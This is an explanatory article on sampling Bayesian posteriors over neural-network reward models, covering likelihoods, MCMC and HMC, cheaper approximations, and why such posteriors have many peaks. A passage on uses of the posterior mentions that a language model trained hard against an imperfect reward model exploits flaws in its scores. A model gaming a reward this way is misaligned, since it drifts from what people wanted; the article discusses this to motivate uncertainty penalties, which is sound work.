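# Sampling the Posterior over Neural-Network Reward Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo

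## What is a posterior over reward models, and why would anyone want one?

A reward model, also called a utility model, is a function that scores outcomes, giving higher scores to those a person prefers. The outcomes might be the movements of a robot arm or the answers of a chatbot. Engineers use reward models when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. They collect data on people's choices and fit a function that reproduces them. For chatbots, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

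A finite set of choices never fully determines the reward function. Bayesian inference represents this uncertainty by spreading probability over all the candidate reward models, according to how well each one fits the choices and how plausible it was beforehand. The resulting distribution is the posterior. When the reward model is a neural network, nobody can write the posterior out in full, so people draw samples from it or settle for an approximation. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by taking a random walk through the candidate models that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC is attractive because it does not fix the posterior's shape in advance, whereas most methods that need less computation do.

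### Scores from choices

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a public collection of human judgements on chatbot answers and a typical neural reward model. The reward model is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters, plus a layer that turns the network's internal representation at the end of an answer into a single number, the answer's score. We write r(a) for the score of outcome a, and θ for all the parameters that determine the scores.

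To learn θ from comparisons one needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of the observed choices under each candidate. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) names the Bradley-Terry model as the most popular choice:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95, so the person usually chooses the better outcome but sometimes chooses the worse one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap matters. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level.

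Demonstrations are the other kind of data. A person drives a car or steers a robot, and the learner works back from her actions to the reward she was after; the field calls this inverse reinforcement learning. The usual likelihood is the Boltzmann model of a demonstrator:

P(a in s) = exp(α Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q\*(s, a′))

In this formula, s is the situation, a is the action she took, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to her. Q\*(s, a) is the total future reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The number α measures how reliably she chooses good actions. When α is zero she chooses at random, and as α grows without limit, her probability of taking the best action approaches one. Ramachandran and Amir used this likelihood in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) to derive a probability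 distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour.

The Boltzmann model reduces to Bradley-Terry when the demonstrator has two options, α is 1, and plain scores replace Q\*. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) builds a general framework on this connection, treating a comparison as a choice between two visible options and a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done. The practical difference is in computing Q\*. The reward model supplies the two scores for a comparison directly, but with a demonstration the learner may have to solve a whole planning problem for each candidate reward before it can evaluate the likelihood, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

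Neither kind of data is very good. A comparison carries at most one bit of information. Demonstrations carry more, but Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, lists reasons to distrust them: robot arms with many joints are hard to steer, and one group of researchers found that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Even flawless demonstrations leave the reward wide open. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that infinitely many reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal. (A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, to take the silliest one.)

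Both formulas are also guesses about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to other plausible accounts of noisy choice, such as random-utility models, in which a person maximises a randomly disturbed version of her utility. If the formula is wrong, the posterior will be wrong too, and more data can concentrate it on the wrong reward models.

### From a best fit to a posterior

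Ordinary training searches for the θ that makes the observed choices most probable and throws the rest away. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) puts it, this provides "no notion of uncertainty about the learned preferences". Bayes' rule keeps the rest:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, and D is the data. The prior p(θ) is the probability of each parameter setting before seeing the data. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the product of the Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann probabilities of all the choices, assuming each choice depends only on the options and the reward function, not on earlier answers. The denominator p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require summing the prior times the likelihood over every possible network, which is infeasible,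 but MCMC uses only the ratio of the posterior at two points, in which p(D) cancels.

Choosing the prior takes some judgement. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states should have negligible reward, and a prior with peaks at both extremes when a few goal states matter a great deal. When data arrives in batches, the posterior from one batch can serve as the prior for the next. Bıyık, for example, uses demonstrations to form a rough initial belief about the reward and then refines it with comparisons.

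To predict a new choice, one averages over the posterior. With M samples θ₁, …, θ_M in hand, the predictive average is

P(a preferred to b | D) ≈ (1/M) Σ σ(r_m(a) − r_m(b))

where r_m is the reward function that sample θ_m produces. The average is over predictions; nobody averages the parameters themselves.

For example, suppose a woman reads three summaries of the same article. Summary a is terse, b is long and vague, and c is long and detailed. She prefers a to b and c to b. Suppose too that only three reward functions are possible, each with a prior probability of one third, and that all three give b a score of 0. Fixing b's score is harmless because only differences between scores matter.

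| Candidate | r(a) | r(c) | P(a over b) | P(c over b) | Likelihood of both | Posterior | P(a over c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁, likes brevity | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 38.3% | 0.88 |
| R₂, leans towards detail | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 35.4% | 0.27 |
| R₃, cares only for detail | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 26.2% | 0.05 |

R₁ fits only slightly better than the other two candidates. If we keep only R₁, we predict with 88% confidence that she prefers the terse summary to the detailed one. The predictive average over all three is 45%, because the other two both favor the detailed summary.

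The example uses numbers chosen to make the flip visible. After a few hundred comparisons among the same three summaries, one candidate would probably hold nearly all the weight, and the best fit and the average would agree. Comparisons rarely settle a neural reward model's scores this well, because the model has to score answers unlike any that its annotators compared.

### What the spread is good for

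One use of the posterior is choosing which question to ask the person next. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, pick the question with the largest information gain, which is the uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew her reward function. They estimate both uncertainties from posterior samples.

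In the example, the answer to "a or c?" has 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Of these, 0.57 come from her inconsistency, which no reward model can remove, and the other 0.42 come from uncertainty about her reward, which her answer would reduce. Asking "a or b?" a second time would gain only 0.14 bits. A single best-fitting model can't be used to compare questions this way, because it includes no uncertainty about her reward and so gives every question an information gain of exactly zero.

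Caution is another use. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes the trouble with training a language model hard against an imperfect reward model: the training exploits the flaws in the scores and drifts away from what people wanted. Several groups therefore subtract a penalty from a score when the plausible reward models disagree about it. The terse summary scores anywhere from 0 to 3 in the table, while the detailed one never falls below 1, so a cautious system would lean towards detail. (Whether an error in the posterior actually alters such a decision depends on the decision.)

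The spread also lets a system report how sure it is, and one can check those reports. If a reward model assigns a probability of 80% to each of a thousand predictions, about 800 of them should come true, a property statisticians call calibration. However, in the same comparison's experiments, the network's size and starting point had the largest effect on performance, and the comparison suggests that most earlier work would have gained from choosing them better.

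### Modes, and two other things called multimodal

A network's parameters vary continuously, so the posterior over them is a density, like a landscape whose height at each point is the plausibility of that parameter setting. A mode is a local maximum, or peak, from which every small step leads down. A multimodal posterior has several modes with lower ground between them.

The three candidates in the table all belong to the same mode. The reward function halfway between R₁ and R₃, with r(a) = 1.5 and r(c) = 2, gives her two choices a likelihood of 0.72, which is higher than either R₁ or R₃ gives them. Separate modes appear when the settings between them fit worse than those on either side, which is very common with neural networks.

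It can happen with demonstrations too. Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps returning to a state s₁, where her next action leads at random to s₁, s₂ or s₃. She may value s₁ itself, or she may value s₂ or s₃ and return to s₁ only to get there. Ramachandran and Amir call the posterior in such problems "typically multimodal" and conclude that its highest point represents it poorly and its mean is a better summary.

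Choi and Kim later objected to using the posterior mean, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues recount. The mean averages over many rewards that conflict with the expert's behaviour, and the behaviour that is optimal for the mean may conflict with it too. Choi and Kim preferred the posterior's maximum. Both complaints seem partly right, and both are about reducing the posterior to one reward function. With a set of samples, one can postpone that reduction, at least until somebody needs a single answer.

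In robotics, "multimodal" is also used to describe the reward itself. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one has held cooked meals, and the bottom one has plenty of room but usually holds toys. Different people prefer different shelves, and a "multimodal reward" is a mixture of reward functions, one for each preference. One person can also have several preferences, as when a timid driver drives aggressively because she is late. A multimodal reward describes what people want, whereas a multimodal posterior describes what the learner knows, and either can occur without the other.

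Uncertainty about a reward function is different from disagreement between people. Suppose a thousand people compare the top shelf with the bottom one and split evenly, though almost none of them is indifferent. The single Bradley-Terry model that fits them best gives both shelves the same score. With a flat prior, the posterior for the gap between the two scores has one narrow peak at zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is a bad guide to what these people prefer. In the opposite case, one person with perfectly steady tastes answers a handful of questions, and the posterior over a neural model of her reward has many peaks. Collecting more answers will usually reduce the uncertainty about a reward function, but it won't resolve the disagreement between the thousand people.

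Myers and colleagues combine the two ideas. They use a simple form of MCMC to sample from a posterior over the mixture's reward functions and each function's share of the data. They had people rank several robot movements at a time, because pairwise comparisons can fail to reveal that there is a mixture.

The other source of confusion, which is more common in current writing on AI, is the use of "multimodal" to describe data that combine text with images or sound. A reward model that scores captioned photographs is multimodal in this sense because of its inputs, regardless of the shape of its posterior. Even a reward model that reads only text can have a posterior with thousands of peaks.

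## What does it mean that MCMC assumes nothing about the posterior's shape?

Bajgar and colleagues call MCMC "agnostic to the shape" of the posterior, which is correct for a run of unlimited length. This property makes MCMC seem like a natural choice for a posterior with thousands of peaks, but a finite run doesn't guarantee it.

### One step of Metropolis-Hastings

Metropolis-Hastings is the basic MCMC algorithm. It produces a chain, which is a list of parameter settings, each generated from the one before. Suppose the latest entry is θ. The algorithm draws a candidate θ′ from a proposal distribution q(θ′ | θ), such as a Gaussian centred on θ, and computes

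A = min(1, [p(θ′ | D) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(θ | D) q(θ′ | θ)])

With probability A, the next entry is θ′. Otherwise the next entry is θ again, and the repeat counts as a new sample. (Leaving out the repeats is a classic bug, because they are what gives plausible settings their extra weight.)

A Gaussian step from θ to θ′ is as likely as the step back, so the two q terms cancel. Bayes' rule then turns the ratio of posteriors into

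p(θ′ | D) / p(θ | D) = [p(D | θ′) p(θ′)] / [p(D | θ) p(θ)]

The constant p(D) has dropped out because it is the same number at both points.

In the earlier example of the woman with the three summaries, b's score is still fixed at 0, but r(a) and r(c) can now take any value. Each has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The chain is at r(a) = 1.5 and r(c) = 2, and the candidate is R₁, which rewards brevity.

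| | Current setting | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| r(a), r(c) | 1.5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Likelihood of her two choices | 0.720 | 0.696 |
| Prior, up to a constant | 0.458 | 0.287 |
| Product | 0.330 | 0.200 |

The ratio of the products is 0.61, so the algorithm accepts the candidate with probability 0.61. To do this, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. The chain moves to the candidate if the number is below 0.61 and stays where it is otherwise.

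To see why this rule works, suppose the chain's position already follows the posterior, and compare the traffic between these two settings. Moves from the current setting to the candidate occur in proportion to 0.330 × 0.605 = 0.200. Moves the other way lead uphill, so the algorithm always accepts them, and they occur in proportion to 0.200 × 1 = 0.200. The two flows are equal. This holds for any pair, because

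p(θ | D) q(θ′ | θ) A(θ → θ′) = min( p(θ | D) q(θ′ | θ), p(θ′ | D) q(θ | θ′) )

and the right-hand side stays the same if we swap θ and θ′. Statisticians call this equality detailed balance. No region gains or loses probability overall, so a chain that has reached the posterior keeps following it.

Reaching it in the first place takes a further condition, called ergodicity. Roughly, the chain must be able to get from any starting point to every region that has posterior probability, without falling into a fixed cycle. Then averages along the chain converge to averages over the posterior:

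(1/M) Σ f(θ_m) → ∫ f(θ) p(θ | D) dθ as M grows

Here f is any function with a finite posterior average, such as the predicted probability that she prefers the terse summary to the detailed one.

The algorithm uses only the ratio of the posterior's densities at two points, and this derivation doesn't involve a peak, a Gaussian or a width. This is all we mean by saying that MCMC assumes nothing about the posterior's shape.

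### What the gradient buys

Random jumps explore a neural network's parameters poorly. Bajgar and colleagues note that the algorithm rejects most large jumps, while small ones yield nearly identical samples. A random walk of 100 small steps typically ends only about 10 step lengths from where it began. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, calls this kind of sampling "hopelessly slow" for anything but toy networks.

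Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the posterior to make much longer moves. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, pictures a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The puck's position is the parameter setting θ, and the height of the surface is U(θ) = −log[p(D | θ) p(θ)], so the posterior's peaks become hollows. The puck also has a momentum v, and with a mass of 1 its total energy is

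H(θ, v) = U(θ) + v·v / 2

Each iteration begins with a random kick, a fresh v drawn from a Gaussian. The computer then simulates the slide in L short "leapfrog" steps of size ε:

v ← v − (ε/2) ∇U(θ)

θ ← θ + ε v

v ← v − (ε/2) ∇U(θ)

At the end of the trajectory, the sampler accepts the new position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)); otherwise, it records the old position again.

*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) points out that a perfect simulation would never produce a rejection, because frictionless motion conserves energy. Leapfrog steps nearly conserve it. For example, a single parameter with a standard Gaussian posterior might start at θ = 0 with v = 1 and ε = 0.3. The first half-kick changes nothing because the slope at 0 is zero. The position then moves to 0.3, and the second half-kick lowers v to 0.955. The energy rises from 0.500 to 0.501, so the acceptance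 probability is 99.9%. In the same example, Euler's method, which updates position and momentum from the same old values, multiplies the energy by 1.09 at every step, so the puck keeps spiralling outwards.

The leapfrog scheme also preserves volume, so the acceptance rule needs no correction for stretching. Reversing the momentum makes the scheme run backwards. *LazyHMC* (2026) attributes this reversibility to the symmetric order of half-kick, drift and half-kick.

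With 100 leapfrog steps, the puck can travel nearly 100 step lengths, instead of the 10 or so typical of a random walk, because it keeps going in roughly the same direction. Each step requires about one gradient evaluation (*HMC*, 2019). In an example from Neal's 2022 talk, an image classifier with 239,370 parameters, the energy error stays within roughly 0.3 over about 100 steps. Even a rise of 0.3 would give an acceptance probability of 74%, which is remarkably high for a jump in that many dimensions.

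HMC's step size and trajectory length need tuning. *Understanding the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo through its Physics Fundamentals and Examples* (2025) explains that steps that are too large cause rejections, while steps that are too small bring back the random walk. A trajectory that runs too long turns back toward its starting point. The no-U-turn sampler (NUTS) sets the trajectory length automatically, and both Bajgar and colleagues and Zhou and Biyik use it for reward learning. HMC still explores locally, and *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) cautions that it has difficulty crossing the barriers between separate basins.

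### What the cheaper methods fix in advance

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a family of distributions q and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives the usual measure of distance, the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(θ) log[ q(θ) / p(θ | D) ] dθ

The posterior contains the unknown p(D), so one maximises log p(D) − KL(q ‖ p), which can be estimated without knowing either term separately. Usually q is a Gaussian that treats every weight as independent of the others, which excludes many possible posteriors. For example, if the woman compares a with c directly, her answer makes r(a) and r(c) dependent, and a family of independent Gaussians can't represent that dependence.

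The reverse KL divergence also favours covering a single peak. Suppose the posterior over one parameter has two equal peaks at −5 and 5, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A Gaussian that matches one of them has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The best Gaussian centred between them has a standard deviation of about 4.2 and a divergence of 3.3. The formula weights every point by q, so the divergence rises sharply when q covers the nearly empty region between the peaks, but very little when q misses the other peak, where q itself is close to zero. Minimising the divergence therefore leaves out half of the posterior. A richer family, such as a mixture of Gaussians, could represent both peaks, but someone has to choose it beforehand.

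The Laplace approximation assumes even more about the posterior's shape. One trains the network as usual, treats the result as a peak, and centers a Gaussian there. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of U at that point, so a sharply curved peak gets a narrow Gaussian. In the two-peak example, this gives a Gaussian at −5 or at 5, depending on where training ended. In his talk, Neal dismisses such approximations because the true posterior of a neural network is far from Gaussian.

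Kalman filtering also maintains a Gaussian but updates it after every answer. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) uses an extended Kalman filter to learn from people who push a robot arm onto a better path, and Zhou and Biyik apply one to neural reward models. Their filter has a mean μ and a covariance Σ. When an answer y arrives, it computes

K = Σ Hᵀ (H Σ Hᵀ + V)⁻¹

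μ ← μ + K (y − ŷ)

Here ŷ is the Bradley-Terry prediction at μ, H is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and V is the assumed variance of the noise in the answers. The filter also shrinks Σ in the directions the answer was informative about. The distribution stays Gaussian because the filter replaces the curved Bradley-Terry function with a linear approximation at the current mean.

For a single answer about one score gap, the linear approximation causes little error. Suppose the gap has mean 0 and variance 1, she prefers a, and the noise variance V is 0.25, the true variance of an answer at even odds. The filter then moves the mean to 0.40 and the variance to 0.80, while the exact values are 0.41 and 0.83. Zhou and Biyik instead use a constant noise variance of 0.07. They found performance sensitive to all their noise settings, so the width of their Gaussian depends partly on tuning.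 They also restrict the Gaussian to 200 directions in parameter space, which amounts to assuming no uncertainty in the rest.

Zhou and Biyik say the single peak makes their method suited to one annotator rather than a crowd, but they acknowledge in their appendix that a neural network's posterior can have many peaks even with one annotator.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained from different random starts. Its networks can land on several peaks of the posterior, which a single Gaussian cannot do. But the ensemble represents the posterior as equally weighted points, one per network. If one peak holds 90% of the posterior probability and another 10%, and random starts lead to each equally often, the ensemble will put about half its networks on each. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, note that ensembles approximate the posterior validly only in special cases,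 and that they lack principled weights and don't account for the uncertainty around each network.

Some methods called MCMC also fix much of the posterior's shape. Zhou and Biyik's method trains the whole network with gradient descent, then samples only the last layer with NUTS. This reduces the posterior over the earlier layers to a single point, whatever its shape.

### What MCMC still assumes

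Even full MCMC starts from a prior and a likelihood, and if the likelihood is wrong, the chain converges to the wrong posterior. The prior can matter just as much. In Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, the learner receives 68 answers, which carry at most 68 bits of information, while the network has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers alone. The posterior's shape must therefore be close to the prior's in most directions, and researchers usually choose a Gaussian prior for convenience.

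The chain must also be able to reach every region and have enough time to do so. Neal's model of whether a molecule triggers a biological response had only 17,457 parameters, but its run took ten million leapfrog steps (4,000 iterations of 2,500 steps each) and ten hours on one graphics card.

Finally, one must be able to compute the posterior density up to a constant that does not depend on θ. Comparisons pass this test easily, since the denominator of the Bradley-Terry formula has only two terms. Demonstrations can fail it. Hoegerman and Losey, in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, consider a person who guides a robot arm along a whole trajectory ξ, chosen from a continuous space of trajectories:

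P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β R(ξ′, θ)) dξ′

R is the trajectory's total reward, and β has the same role as α in the Boltzmann model. The normaliser Z(θ) is computed over every trajectory the person could have shown, and it changes with the reward function. In the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, p(D) still cancels, but this leaves a factor Z(θ)/Z(θ′) that nobody can compute exactly for a real robot arm. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable.

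Hoegerman and Losey illustrate the danger with a robot that carries a cup at an angle s between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 (vertical). Two reward functions are equally plausible at the start. A person who wants the cup horizontal has the reward −5(s + 1), and one who wants it vertical has −(π/2 − s). The person demonstrates s = 0. The calculation below uses β = 1.

| | Wants horizontal | Wants vertical |
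|---|---|---|
| exp(R) at s = 0 | 0.0067 | 0.208 |
| Z | 0.00135 | 0.792 |
| Posterior, ignoring Z | 3% | 97% |
| Posterior, with Z | 95% | 5% |

Without Z, the robot concludes the opposite of what the person showed it. The "horizontal" reward function gives every angle a low score, and without Z this counts against it, even though a reward's absolute level should make no difference. Omitting Z is harmless if Z is the same for every θ. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length 1, Hoegerman and Losey prove that this happens only if the possible feature totals form a sphere centred at zero, which is rare in practice.

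The same difficulty appears in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which uses approximations to handle it. The evidence there is a reward function that an engineer wrote, and the normaliser covers all the others she might have written.

*MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) describes a remedy that is exact in theory, the exchange algorithm. It generates an imaginary demonstration w from the model at the candidate θ′, then multiplies the usual acceptance ratio by f(w; θ)/f(w; θ′), where f(ξ; θ) = exp(β R(ξ, θ)). The real demonstration contributes a factor of Z(θ)/Z(θ′), which cancels the Z(θ′)/Z(θ) from the imaginary one.

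Suppose the chain is at "vertical" in the cup example and the candidate is "horizontal". The real demonstration alone gives a ratio of 0.032, so the chain would nearly always reject the candidate. A typical imaginary demonstration from someone who wants the cup horizontal is s = 0.2, which contributes a factor of 102. The product is 3.3, so the chain moves to "horizontal". *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) recasts this procedure as ordinary Metropolis-Hastings on an enlarged space that includes the imaginary data, so the usual guarantee still applies.

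However, w must be an exact sample from the model at θ′, as *Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields* (2013) explains. Such a sample is easy to draw for a cup with one angle but very hard to draw for the trajectories of a robot arm. Hoegerman and Losey therefore use Double Metropolis-Hastings, in which a second chain runs over trajectories to produce an approximate w. Both chains need to run for long enough.

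### A guarantee about the limit

Suppose one posterior has a single peak, and another has the same peak holding 10% of the probability, plus a distant peak holding the other 90%. If we run Metropolis-Hastings on both from the same starting point near the shared peak, with the same random numbers, every acceptance ratio is essentially the same in both runs as long as no candidate lands near the distant peak. The shared peak is ten times lower in the second posterior, but this constant factor cancels in the ratio, as p(D) does. The two runs therefore produce the same samples, and you can't tell from them which posterior they came from.

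The cancellation that makes MCMC possible for neural networks is also why a finite run carries no guarantee. HMC has the same problem, because the gradient of log p near the shared peak is also the same in both cases. Given unlimited time, the second chain would find the distant peak and spend 90% of its steps there. Until then, the samples depend on where the chain started and how far it moves at each step, both of which are chosen in advance.

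A short run is still more flexible than a Gaussian, because it can follow a curved ridge or a lopsided peak without anyone specifying the shape beforehand. But it is agnostic to the shape only within the region it has explored. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue strongly for sampling, concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of compute. They defend sampling as a better approximation than its rivals. That is an empirical claim, and the results could differ between reward models and image classifiers.

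### Dropping the accept-or-reject step

If a sampler can't reach the limit anyway, it may not need to be exact there. Sommer and Rügamer apply this reasoning to the accept-or-reject test. Energy errors add up across parameters, so in a large network the algorithm either rejects most candidates or needs very small steps. The test also requires the likelihood of the whole dataset, which takes a lot of computation compared with a gradient that uses only a small batch. They argue that with small enough steps, the error the test would correct is usually smaller than the errors from a bad starting point and too few samples.

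When the posterior is a one-parameter Gaussian with variance 1, HMC with leapfrog steps of size ε and no accept-or-reject step converges to a Gaussian with variance 1/(1 − ε²/4). At ε = 0.3, this variance is 2.3% too large. With 100 independent samples, the random error in an estimate of the variance is about 14%, and reducing it to 2.3% takes nearly 4,000. Most runs on large networks yield far fewer independent samples than that, so skipping the accept-or-reject step looks worthwhile for them.

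Without rejections, the chain is no longer guaranteed to converge to the posterior. It converges to a slightly different distribution, and running it longer will not remove the difference. At a step size of ε = 1 the variance is 33% too large, and beyond ε = 2 the simulation becomes unstable. Rejections would have revealed a step size like that immediately. Without them, the user has to monitor the energy error separately, and Sommer and Rügamer accept that this error needs to be controlled.

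The evidence is encouraging but indirect. On a standard image-classification task, sampling a network with 11.2 million parameters gave 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for a deep ensemble, and also gave better predicted probabilities. Good predictions don't establish that the samples represent the posterior, because a sampler can outperform an ensemble while missing most of the posterior's peaks.

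Neal recommends skipping the test early in a run, when the chain is still far from the posterior, and using it later. His image-classification run took 11 days and used the exact method, with the test, for only the last 200 of its 500 iterations.

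## Why does a neural-network reward model have a posterior with many peaks?

If the reward is linear in its parameters and the data are comparisons, the posterior has exactly one peak. With a neural network it can have many, because different weights can produce the same reward function and different reward functions can explain the same answers about equally well. Reward learning adds another ambiguity, since some differences between reward functions never affect anyone's choices, but this usually stretches a peak into a ridge rather than adding new peaks.

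### One peak for a linear reward

Suppose the reward is r(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the outcome x, and θ is a list of weights. In comparison i, the person prefers a_i to b_i. The gap between their scores is z_i = θ·d_i, where d_i = φ(a_i) − φ(b_i). With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s on each weight, the Bradley-Terry model gives

log p(θ | D) = Σ log σ(θ·d_i) − |θ|²/(2s²) + constant

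Now walk through weight space in a straight line, in some direction u of length 1, and ask how this function bends. The second derivative of log σ(z) is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and each gap changes at the constant rate u·d_i. The second derivative of the log posterior along the line is therefore

−Σ σ(z_i)(1 − σ(z_i)) (u·d_i)² − 1/s²

No term in the sum is positive, and the prior's term is strictly negative, so the log posterior bends downwards along every straight line. A density with this property is called strictly log-concave. It can't have two peaks, because the log posterior would have to go down and come up again on the line between them, which would require it to bend upwards somewhere.

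One example is the woman with the three summaries, where the posterior's only peak is at about 1.04 for both r(a) and r(c). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the peak under a Gaussian prior is also the best fit under a penalty on squared weights. Ordinary training with this penalty will therefore find the same peak from any starting point.

Even with one peak, the posterior is generally not Gaussian for any finite number of comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) rewrites it as a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians.

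The proof also applies to some neural reward models. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, sample only the last layer of a trained network, as Zhou and Biyik do. The frozen layers serve as φ, so a Gaussian prior on the last layer gives the posterior a single peak.

### Where the proof breaks

If the whole network can vary, the gap z_i = r_θ(a_i) − r_θ(b_i) no longer changes at a constant rate along a line. The second derivative of the log posterior gains the term

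Σ (1 − σ(z_i)) z_i″

where z_i″ is the second derivative of the gap along the line. It is zero for a linear reward. For a network it can be positive, and where it outweighs the other terms the log posterior bends upwards, which leaves room for a valley. The factor 1 − σ(z_i) is the probability that the model gave to the answer she did not choose. So the extra term is nearly silent where the model already predicts her answers well, and valleys tend to lie where it predicts them badly.

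The proof also assumes comparison data and a log-concave prior, which don't always hold in reward learning. The Boltzmann likelihood for demonstrations contains Q\*, which is a maximum over all the demonstrator's possible plans. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so demonstrations can produce several peaks even when the reward is linear. Ramachandran and Amir's prior for goal states has peaks at both extremes, so it is not log-concave.

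### Two peaks, one reward function

The smallest useful network has one hidden unit:

r(x) = v tanh(wx)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Give v and w standard normal priors, and suppose the person prefers x = 1 to x = −1 in each of n comparisons. The gap is 2v tanh(w), so

log p(v, w | D) = n log σ(2v tanh w) − (v² + w²)/2 + constant

At any peak both slopes are zero, which requires

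v = 2n(1 − σ) tanh w and w = 2n(1 − σ) v / cosh² w

with σ evaluated at the gap. The first equation gives v and w the same sign, so the gap can't be negative and 1 − σ is at most ½. With n = 1, this makes |v| at most |tanh w| and |w| at most |v|. Since |tanh w| is smaller than |w| everywhere except at zero, the only solution is v = w = 0.

With two or more comparisons, the posterior has two peaks, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Close to the origin, the log posterior is roughly nvw − (v² + w²)/2, where n is the number of comparisons. Along the diagonal v = w = t this equals (n − 1)t², which rises in both directions away from the origin when n ≥ 2.

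| Comparisons | Peaks at (v, w) | Height relative to the origin | P(1 over −1) at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | ±(0.70, 0.62) | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| 10 | ±(1.46, 1.05) | 77 | 0.91 |

A chain has to pass through v = 0 or w = 0 to get from one peak to the other. The reward is constant there, so every answer has probability ½. The origin is the highest such point, so the third column gives the depth of the valley.

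But both peaks represent the same reward function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two sign changes cancel. A chain that stayed at one peak would still give the right predictions.

Larger networks have many more of these copies. In a layer of H tanh units, each unit's signs can be flipped independently, which gives 2^H combinations, and the units can be reordered in H! ways. Three units therefore give 8 × 6 = 48 settings with identical outputs. A few settings have fewer distinct copies, such as those with two identical units, or the origin at n = 1, which is its own mirror image. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer et al., 2023) gives the number for a single layer of 128 units as 1.31 × 10^254. Any prior that treats all units and both signs alike gives every copy the same density.

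The number of peaks thus depends on the space in which they are counted. A three-unit network has up to 48 copies of each peak in weight space (the set of parameter values), but these count as one peak in function space (the set of reward functions those values produce). Wiese and colleagues prove that predictions need only one copy of each peak, since the rest add no new functions to the average. They also sampled a network with three layers of 16 tanh units, which has at least 2.6 × 10^54 copies of each parameter setting, and its predictive distribution stabilized after 1,274 samples.

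The copies can still cause errors if a method averages their weights. For example, the average of (v, w) and (−v, −w) is the origin, where the reward is constant. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) finds that an approximation with one peak may settle between equivalent peaks, which worsens both its predictions and its fit to the posterior.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These units have no sign-flip symmetry, but they have a continuous one. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the function unchanged. The likelihood is therefore constant along the curve traced by c, forming a flat ridge. A Gaussian prior favors some points on this ridge over others. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a unit with one incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of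 1 has a log prior of −8.5, ignoring the normalizing constant. Rescaling the weights to 2 and 2 raises the log prior to −4, which makes the prior density about 90 times as high.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) prove in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that each network has exactly one best rescaling under such a prior, so rescaling adds no peaks. But the small networks they trained with the matching penalty never reached that rescaling. Training seems to stop somewhere else along the ridge, so a chain that starts from a trained network will start there too.

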